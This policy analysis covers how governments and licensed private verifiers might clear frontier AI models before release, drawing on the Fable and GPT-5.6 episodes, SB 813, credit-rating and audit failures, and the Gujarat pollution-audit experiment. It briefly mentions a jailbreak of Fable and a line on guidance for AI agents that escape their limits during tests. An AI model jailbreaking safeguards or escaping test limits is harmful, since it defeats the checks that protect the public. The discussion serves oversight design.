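The government lifted the restriction in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and to its own foreign employees. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed blocked until 30 June, when Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored access the next day.

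The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic promised to:

- give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards;
- report significant jailbreaks quickly;
- assign staff and computing power to joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

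Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, but he did not explain in the post which change satisfied him. The new classifier dealt with Amazon's method, while most of the commitments concerned future models. Another developer could not tell from the post whether it would need only a better safeguard or would also have to promise the government more access.

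### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The administration believed a gradual release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model.

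On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials gave feedback. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it was doing this at the government's request but cited no legal order.

OpenAI had used 700,000 hours of computing time on AI chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to attack its own safeguards. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that human testers would spend two more weeks attacking them before the wider launch. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. OpenAI therefore placed it below the Critical threshold in its own framework.

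OpenAI said the government supported a wider release unless further testing raised concerns. The public release was on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI had agreed to the preview as the quickest route to that release, but said it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default".

### Dean Ball's claim

In *What Should Be Done*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in late June, Dean Ball argued that the executive order had nominally set up a voluntary testing programme but had in fact made approval compulsory, and that nobody knew the requirements. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and has since joined OpenAI. He wrote that the views were not OpenAI's, but the company's newest model was under restriction at the time, and he argued that such restrictions hurt developers financially.

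The administration describes its programme as voluntary, and the order's text supports that. Officials also presented the Fable letter as a separate action under export law, aimed at a specific military risk. These are fair objections to Ball's account of the order, which did not authorise the suspension. Anthropic had launched Fable without needing anyone's permission, so the suspension was closer to a recall than to a refused licence.

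GPT-5.6 is better evidence for Ball. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the government had forced its main competitor to withdraw a model, and it would have expected that refusing might bring a similar letter. A request made in those circumstances can work much like an order, even if the company calls its agreement voluntary. OpenAI could not add a customer to the preview without going through the government, so for those two weeks officials had the power of clearance in practice.

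Ball was also right about the missing requirements, since the government had published neither a safety limit nor its criteria for approving customers. Suppose Calder, the invented developer from earlier sections, wanted to release a model as capable as GPT-5.6 that July. It could have tested its filters for months without knowing whether officials wanted them to stop 95% or 99.9% of attacks, or whether officials cared more about who its customers were.

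His prediction that the government would refuse every general release until it had a safety standard was less accurate. Fable returned to the public within days, and GPT-5.6 followed, almost a month before the government finished its framework. Officials were willing to approve releases without a published standard, which is better for developers than a permanent block but no more predictable.

### The framework since August

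The White House completed the voluntary framework by 4 August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

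Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from the tests. The government could still publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge it.

The White House accord of late September relied on auditors instead of government clearance. The June arrangement has therefore become a voluntary programme with unpublished rules. The Commerce Department has lifted its controls on Fable and Mythos, but it has not given up its claimed power to impose them.

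### CAISI's part

CAISI tests models and gives advice. Its report on Fable's safeguards may have helped persuade Lutnick, but he made the decision. The executive order gave CAISI no power to clear models either. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department is one of several agencies to be consulted.

The centre also has trouble doing its existing work. It hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Ball cited reports that other staff had been under a stop-work order for much of the spring. The centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

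In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office (published in Spanish by América TeVé as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*). Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

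The centre still produces technical work. It worked with the company Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for helpful or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It also wrote voluntary guidance with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency on what developers should do when an AI agent escapes its limits during a test.

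### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has a similar role. It tests models before release with developers' cooperation, as it did with Fable, but cannot block a release. Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press.

The institute also does not certify models. When the British government founded it in 2023, the government said that the institute was not a regulator and that its tests were not meant to designate any model as "safe". Fable shows why this is sensible. The institute and the other testers found no universal jailbreak, and Amazon's narrower method did not contradict that finding. A certificate of safety would have claimed much more than their tests could support, and Anthropic could have used it to defend the launch.

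The British arrangement clearly makes the institute responsible for its tests and the developer responsible for the release. In Washington that June, CAISI tested the safeguards, the Commerce Secretary decided on access, and White House offices influenced which companies could use GPT-5.6, so a customer who wanted to challenge a refusal would not have known which of them to ask.

### Third Way's proposal

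Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants Congress to replace this improvisation with compulsory review. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes that someone outside the developer should decide one thing about each frontier model, which is whether it is safe to release. If they decide it is not, the developer would be barred from releasing it to the public.

Sexton suggests that either CAISI or a system of private verifiers licensed by the government could make the decision. CAISI could use classified information and work with the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He would give defenders of critical infrastructure access first and continue the safety checks after release.

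Sexton says a refusal should be "time-bound and reversible to whatever extent possible", but he does not set a number of days or describe an appeal. It is therefore unclear whether a refused developer would have to fix a particular fault, wait for a new test or go to court. He does want the evaluations to be as transparent as practicable, which would at least help the developer understand the reasons for the refusal.

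He also wants to raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year. He puts the current budget at $15 million, though the Associated Press later put it at $10 million.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills would give the federal government stronger powers over releases. The American AI Security Act comes closest to government clearance. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced it on 10 November, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It relies on licensed verifiers and emergency orders.

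| | June executive order | American AI Security Act | FRONTIER Act | Third Way's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone approve the model before release? | No | Generally, the developer must carry out the NSA's recommendations first | No | Yes |
| Who can stop a release? | Nobody, under the order itself | The NSA, through its recommendations | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | CAISI or licensed verifiers |
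| Time limits | Up to 30 days of government access | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Verifiers must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours | Refusals must be temporary, but with no fixed length |
| Status | Signed 2 June 2026 | Referred to two House committees | Introduced in the House | Published 20 August 2026 |

Under the American AI Security Act, developers would have to give the NSA access before a first release and again after substantial changes. Suppose Calder submits a model on 1 March. The NSA has until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April with the extension. If the NSA recommends a stronger filter on 20 April, Calder will generally have to add it before launch. If the NSA has not finished by 30 April, Calder can release the model anyway.

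This deadline prevents officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But it would also let dangerous models through if there were too few reviewers. The NSA would be most likely to miss the deadline for new models that are hard to test, and those are the models that most need its review.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency order could apply while a company is still developing a model. Sexton points out that neither the verifier nor the government would have to approve each model before its release. If nobody noticed an imminent danger, the release would go ahead.

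Gottheimer is already looking to the next Congress for legislation. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The case for government clearance

Unlike a private evaluator, a government can require every developer to submit its models, including a company that would never invite METR in, and can enforce a refusal to approve one. It also has secret information that bears on the decision. For example, intelligence officers may know that a hostile state is searching for flaws in the software that controls American water systems. A model that finds such flaws would then be more dangerous than its public test scores suggest, but an outside evaluator would not know that. Gottheimer similarly argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

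Anthropic objected to the suspension of Fable but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Anthropic had just lost access to its best product and had good reason to oppose such a power, so its support carries some weight, though a common rule would also restrict its competitors.

### Political control

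The same power lets officials punish a company for unrelated reasons. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Sexton asks whether the government would have treated a similar jailbreak of an OpenAI model the same way.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later makes it less likely that officials were simply targeting Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request and a short preview, while Anthropic received a letter threatening criminal penalties. This may be because Anthropic had already released its model and reportedly resisted requests to withdraw it. Without published criteria, officials cannot easily show that they held both companies to the same standard.

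Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove noted that investors might worry that the government could switch off the company's models whenever it chose. A company in that position may agree to demands that have little to do with safety.

### Delay and expertise

Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If major models come out about every 110 days, the 18-day suspension took up 16% of that interval. A full 60-day review under the American AI Security Act would take up 55%. Reviewers could reduce the loss by starting before the model was ready for release, but they would then have to check that later changes had not made it more dangerous.

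Ball also thinks that developers can improve safeguards only by watching many people use their models. Limited releases provide some of that experience, but 20 approved companies will not try everything that millions of users would. This is a good reason to widen access in stages, but not to open the first stage to everyone.

A longer review is useful only if the reviewers know what to look for. CAISI has lost staff and two directors, and the developers it tests can pay experts far more than it can. An agency with few specialists may rely on the developer's evidence, refuse anything unfamiliar, or react to whichever outside report reaches a senior official first. The Fable suspension fits the last description, since it came after Amazon's report, when the government and others had already tested the model for weeks.

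### An agreed scale for jailbreaks

Officials also lack an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily someone could discover it.

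By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on effort, since it essentially involved asking Fable to read code and fix the flaws. An official who cared most about ease of use could reach a different conclusion from one who cared most about new abilities. To turn the scores into a rule for releases, the government would have to decide how much each point counts and what total justifies a refusal.

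If the government made those decisions in law, a developer could test its model against the limit before applying, and a court could check whether officials had followed it. The government would also be accountable if it set the limit in the wrong place. It avoided that responsibility in June by restricting the two models without publishing a limit.

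## Licensed private verifiers: the proposal and California's SB 813

Government clearance depends on officials who can judge a frontier model, and agencies have few of them. Under one proposal, private firms would judge the models, and the government would license and supervise the firms. Supporters call these firms private regulators or independent verification organisations (IVOs). In September 2026 California passed a law on IVOs, SB 813, but no developer has to use one, and an IVO cannot stop a release.

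### How the market would work

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed that governments make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. An earlier version appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), and they published a revised one in 2026. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar system of independent verification organizations (IVOs).

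The basic mechanism has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a general principle.
2. Private firms apply for a licence, and the government approves those that can show their methods achieve the outcome.
3. A developer chooses one of the licensed firms and pays it.
4. The firm examines the developer or its model, and either certifies that it meets the outcome or refuses.
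5. The government checks the firm's work, and can suspend or revoke its licence if it passes models that it should have failed.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government could require testing that gives "high confidence" that a model will not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and which testing firms can provide it. Developers would have to sign a contract with one of those firms by a set date. The panel could replace this general requirement with specific limits as the science improved.

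This arrangement is meant to separate political questions from technical ones. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide, for example, how much extra risk of an attack to accept in return for a better biology assistant. Private firms would work out how to measure that risk, because Hadfield and Clark think firms with investors and well-paid engineers will do so faster than officials can. A firm could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy different governments through one verifier.

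Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that much of the necessary expertise already exists at organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, and in security and audit firms. In their view, the field lacks a system that requires independent evaluation and rewards the people who do it.

### Compulsory and optional versions

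Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a developer must have a regulator but can switch to a different one. The regulator can write rules, monitor the developer and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. It could presumably also order a developer to hold back a model, although the biological weapons example does not cover what would happen to a model that failed.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version, in which companies seek verification to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". A developer that doesn't take part, or that fails verification, can still release its model.

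The two versions also differ on penalties. Keller Scholl, an AI policy researcher, points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that Fathom's verifiers have no penalty they can impose without giving up their own income. For example, if Calder, the invented developer, skipped a promised test, one of Hadfield and Clark's regulators could fine it $2 million and keep it as a client. A Fathom verifier would have to either overlook the lapse or withhold the certificate and risk losing Calder's business.

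Supporters have backed both optional and mandatory versions. In a statement published by Fathom, Hadfield praised an optional scheme in Connecticut. She and Freedman also support the FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, according to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The verifiers would audit these developers' risk management and report to federal officials.

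### What a certificate is worth in court

Developers need a reason to volunteer for inspection, and proposals usually offer them protection from lawsuits. An early proposal from Fathom would have given certified companies an affirmative defence against claims for injury and property damage. An affirmative defence lets a defendant win even if the facts alleged against it are true.

Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, suggested a narrower bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A private body would confirm that a developer met a "heightened standard of care", and the developer would gain protection from claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball would apply the standard to the whole company, including its internal models, because individual models change too quickly.

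Suppose a criminal uses Calder's model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $40 million. The hospital can recover the money from Calder if it proves that Calder's carelessness caused the loss, unless Calder has a certificate that gives it a full affirmative defence. The hospital can still sue the criminal, who may be untraceable or have no money. It might also try to sue the verifier, but the two had no contract and the verifier may be a small firm. The loss would probably fall on the hospital, its insurer or its patients, none of whom chose the verifier.

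This protection can make an optional certificate very valuable. If Calder puts its chance of losing such a case in a given year at 10%, the certificate saves it an expected $4 million a year, so it would willingly pay a verifier $1 million for one. If the verifier refused to grant the certificate, Calder could still launch, but at an expected extra cost of $4 million a year.

The bargain is reasonable if verification makes developers much more careful, since fewer people would be harmed. If the verifier is lenient, the public gets little extra safety, and victims still lose their claims against the developer.

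### SB 813 from first version to law

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, was at first close to Fathom's proposal. The law firm Pillsbury described an early version as a "certification shield". Under that version, the attorney general would designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations, to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have an affirmative defence against some claims.

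By the end of 2025 the shield had become a rebuttable presumption, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, but the injured person could present evidence that it had not. In the hospital's case, an email showing that Calder had hidden a failed test from its verifier might have been enough to rebut the presumption.

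A January 2026 rewrite of the bill removed both the presumption and the certification of models. It proposed a state commission to designate the verifiers, now called IVOs (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the June version, the Business and Consumer Services Agency would designate the IVOs using criteria written by the commission. The commission would also write one set of standards for compliance with state law and another for developers that want to show they go well beyond it.

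The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a 1 July hearing, records this objection and an amendment restoring a small legal benefit for audited companies. Legislators later dropped the commission and its two sets of standards but kept the amendment.

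Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. LawAI had written prematurely in August that it had failed, but the signed bill does not include the liability shield LawAI described.

| | 2025 versions | June 2026 version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates verifiers? | The attorney general | The Business and Consumer Services Agency, using a new commission's criteria | The Government Operations Agency |
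| What do verifiers do? | Certify models and withdraw certificates | Assess models against an advanced safety standard | Assess risks and audit company controls |
| What is the effect in court? | An affirmative defence, later a rebuttable presumption | None until the July amendment | An audit is relevant evidence |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | No |

#### What survived

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), keeps the licensing of verifiers. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what an IVO must show to qualify and when the state can suspend or remove one. Grounds for removal include conflicts of interest, weak cybersecurity and false statements in audit reports. An executive order of 18 September moved some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

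SB 813 does not specify the safety outcomes that models must meet. An applicant to become an independent verification organization (IVO) proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent. Two IVOs could therefore hold the same model to different limits.

A developer may pay its independent verification organization (IVO) at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. SB 813 gives IVOs no right to see a developer's models or records, so their access depends on their contract with the developer. Each IVO must report to the state every year on its methods, governance and funding, but it does not have to report its findings about any model.

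Little of the legal protection remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Calder's lawyers could present the audit as evidence of care, and the hospital's lawyers could reply that it was too narrow or that Calder ignored its recommendations. The clause applies whether or not the developer passed the audit, so a critical report might help the hospital more than Calder.

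#### Whether an IVO can stop a release

Under SB 813, an IVO cannot stop a release. The law states that it does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California.

Suppose a developer hires an independent verification organisation (IVO), which finds that a new model can coach an amateur through making a toxin. The IVO can report this and decline to give a favourable assessment, but the developer can still release the model immediately or hire another IVO. The developer remains responsible for the release. The IVO is responsible for the quality of its own work and could lose its designation if it misrepresented its findings.

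SB 813 and AB 1405, the companion law that registers auditors, make outside assessment easier to arrange and perhaps easier to trust. The framework is voluntary, according to McNerney's own office, so a developer can still release a model that only it has evaluated. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* nonetheless described the laws as designed to prevent companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology.

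The law may still put some pressure on developers. BSA, a software industry association, opposed the bill partly because it could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated IVO. For example, business customers might start asking for an IVO's report before they buy. Newsom's executive order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies, which would give them a larger role than the law does.

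Connecticut's law offers developers more. According to LawAI, the state may approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years, and their certificates would help companies in court without protecting them completely.

### Credit-rating agencies before 2008

Scholl's main objection is that developers will choose lenient verifiers, as banks chose lenient credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. The banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to grade each package's risk, with AAA as the safest grade. If someone at the agency thought a package did not deserve AAA, the bank would take it to a more lenient competitor.

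An agency that refused lost the fee immediately, while the penalty for an inaccurate rating came about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten the firm's survival. Ratings stopped matching the real risks, and Scholl thinks the agencies contributed directly to the recession that followed.

He expects AI verifiers to compete on speed and price while doing only the minimum that the government requires. Customers may not push them to do more. The buyer of a building wants a strict fire inspection because she would bear the loss if it burned. But a company that buys access to Calder's model may prefer a lenient verifier, because most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people.

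Hadfield and Clark also discuss the rating agencies, but blame the lack of supervision. They write that the agencies were deliberately shielded from liability for their errors and that the government did not formally oversee them. Scholl points out that the government had certified the agencies, as it would certify IVOs. These accounts are compatible, because a government can certify a firm and then fail to check its work. The two sides disagree about whether officials would supervise AI verifiers any better.

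### The supporters' reply

Hadfield and Clark reply that licensed regulators should not be able to compete on safety, because the government sets the required outcome. They would compete on cost and efficiency instead. A regulator that lowered the standard to win clients would lose its licence, and its competitors would have a reason to expose it. Officials would need to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

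That last advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so supervising three or four verifiers would not be much easier than supervising the developers. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. With so few potential clients, verifiers would find it very hard to refuse any of them.

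They also concede that their system works only if governments are willing to regulate the private regulators, and that this takes money and technical staff. Governments would still need some of the expertise they lack, and that lack was one reason for using private firms.

Even a willing government would struggle to judge verifiers by their outcomes if the outcome was a rare disaster. Accident rates can soon identify a lax regulator of self-driving cars, because there are many accidents to count. Suppose instead that one in 100 models passed by a lenient verifier causes a catastrophe, compared with one in 1,000 for a careful verifier. After each has passed ten models, the chances of a clean record are:

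Lenient: 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

Careful: 0.999^10 ≈ 0.99

Both verifiers would probably have a clean record, even though the lenient one was ten times as dangerous. To tell them apart, officials would have to examine the tests directly, as Hadfield and Clark's expert panel would, or secretly give each verifier a model with a known fault.

### The price of a false pass

A simple calculation shows how strict the supervision would have to be. Suppose a verifier knows that a model should fail. If it refuses, it loses a client worth $5 million. If it passes the model, there is a 5% chance that someone exposes the false pass, and the penalty is then $20 million. The expected penalty is

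0.05 × $20 million = $1 million

The false pass costs $1 million on average and saves $5 million, so a verifier that cared only about money would pass the model. In general, a false pass pays whenever

probability of exposure × penalty < value of the client

With a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $100 million to change the decision. With a $20 million penalty, the chance of exposure would have to exceed 25%. A government could also raise both, for example to a 10% chance of exposure and a penalty above $50 million.

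Real penalties can be much smaller. Scholl cites a $745,000 fine for the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Even if an auditor were certain to be caught, a fine of that size would be less than the loss of a $5 million client.

The calculation leaves out reputation and the loss of the licence. Suppose the verifier has ten clients worth $5 million each and would lose them all if exposed. Exposure would then cost it $70 million, including the $20 million penalty. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $3.5 million, which is still less than the value of the client. But the chance would need to exceed only about 7% for the expected cost to outweigh that value, so the threat of losing the licence helps a good deal if it is credible. It may not be credible, because Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms when so few would be left,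 and a market with three AI verifiers would have the same problem.

Many evaluators would refuse out of professional duty to sign a false report at any price, and some entered the field because they fear a catastrophe. But the evidence is often ambiguous, and a verifier that would never pass a model it knew to be dangerous might still give an important client the benefit of the doubt. This leniency is harder for a supervisor to prove than a deliberately false report.

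Delay weakens deterrence. At 7% interest, the $20 million penalty is worth about $10 million today if it arrives ten years later, and the expected penalty falls to about $0.5 million. A firm's assets also limit how large a penalty can be, because a firm with $30 million cannot pay $100 million.

### Taking away the lenient choice

In the calculation, a refusal costs the verifier $5 million only if the developer can hire another verifier. A government could forbid developers to take a rejected model to another verifier until they had fixed the fault. The developer could still change verifiers when the contract ended, so the verifier would still be under some pressure to approve.

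Random assignment would remove more of the incentive to be lenient, because verifiers could not win clients that way. Reformers discussed random assignment for credit rating agencies, and an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested it alongside changes to their pay. Scholl objects that it would destroy the competition meant to make verifiers improve their methods. The objection has some merit, but a government could still reward better methods, for instance by assigning more work to verifiers that find more of the faults it has planted.

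LawAI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. An insurer that judged Calder too leniently would have to help pay for the hospital's $40 million loss, while a verifier might lose nothing. But a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer can pay. Insurers would also need good evidence about the models, and Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers cannot price catastrophic AI risk today because nobody they trust supplies that evidence. An insurer could hire a verifier itself, and would have a reason to choose a strict one.

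## Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment and company accounts

Between 2009 and 2011, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when factories can no longer choose their pollution auditors or set the auditors' pay. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. US law on company accounts, the usual model for AI audits, lets companies hire their own auditors but limits the auditors' other business and has inspectors check their work.

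### Pollution audits under the old system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring heavily polluting plants to send a yearly audit to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Most of the plants in the later experiment were textile factories, which hired and paid private audit firms. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution and recommended improvements.

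The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

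### The four changes

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator on a new audit system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 in the old one.

The new system made four changes:

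- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again. These "backchecks" were unannounced and typically came about ten days after the auditor's visit.
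- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading for each pollutant with the backcheck:

Δ = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. Suppose the backcheck found 250 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, the auditor reported 140, and the standard deviation is 100. The score is (140 − 250) / 100 = −1.1, a serious underreport. The researchers averaged the air and water scores separately, then averaged the two results.

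The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

### The effect on false reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but these backchecks found 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the backchecks found only 19% in that range. The auditors seem to have preferred readings that were low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

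Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more honestly at plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

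### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the small difference in air pollution could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the four researchers' research network, describes the result as a 28% cut in emissions, but the original paper does not use that measure.

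The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to punish it, and the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit.

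The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few old-system plants with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They considered the high readings genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Every plant in the new system had randomly assigned auditors, central payment and backchecks, so the experiment cannot show how much each measure contributed to the improvement or whether any of them would have worked alone.

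Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor paid a higher fee could keep the extra money and do no more work. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

Pay for accuracy started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Under the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonuses began. There was no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence on backchecks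 is weaker still. At old-system plants, auditors who had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately.

Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now picks the auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can, and the plant pays a fixed fee. In the experiment, plants did not pay the auditors, so the results do not directly show how well this version works. But a plant that can't choose its auditor or change the fee has little chance to reward a lenient one.

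India's national rules of August 2025 also assign auditors at random. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails as long as the reasons are in writing and a senior official approves. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students published by Law and Other Things, objects that this makes the audit merely advisory and that nobody has to publish the reports.

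### The audit of company accounts

A company's managers prepare its accounts and are responsible for them. The auditor checks the evidence and gives an opinion. For example, if managers report $500 million in sales, the auditor might compare a sample of invoices with payments and test the software that records prices. She does not decide whether the company should sell its products or whether anyone should buy its shares. The U.S. Code defines an audit report as a document that either gives the audit firm's opinion or states that the firm cannot give one.

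The current American rules followed the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and inflated its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. In 2002 the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which changed three things.

First, it barred audit firms from selling certain services, such as some kinds of consulting, to a client while auditing its accounts. The partner in charge of an audit must also hand it over to a colleague after a set period. But the company still chooses and pays the firm, through a committee of its board. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted to require companies to change audit firms periodically, but this did not become law.

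Second, it made executives personally responsible for their company's financial reports. Under Section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the reports, as LIMSWiki's *Sarbanes–Oxley Act* explains. An executive who has signed cannot easily blame a subordinate for the contents. The auditor remains responsible for her opinion.

Third, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years.

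### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms on 13 August 2026. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reported these rates:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
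| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
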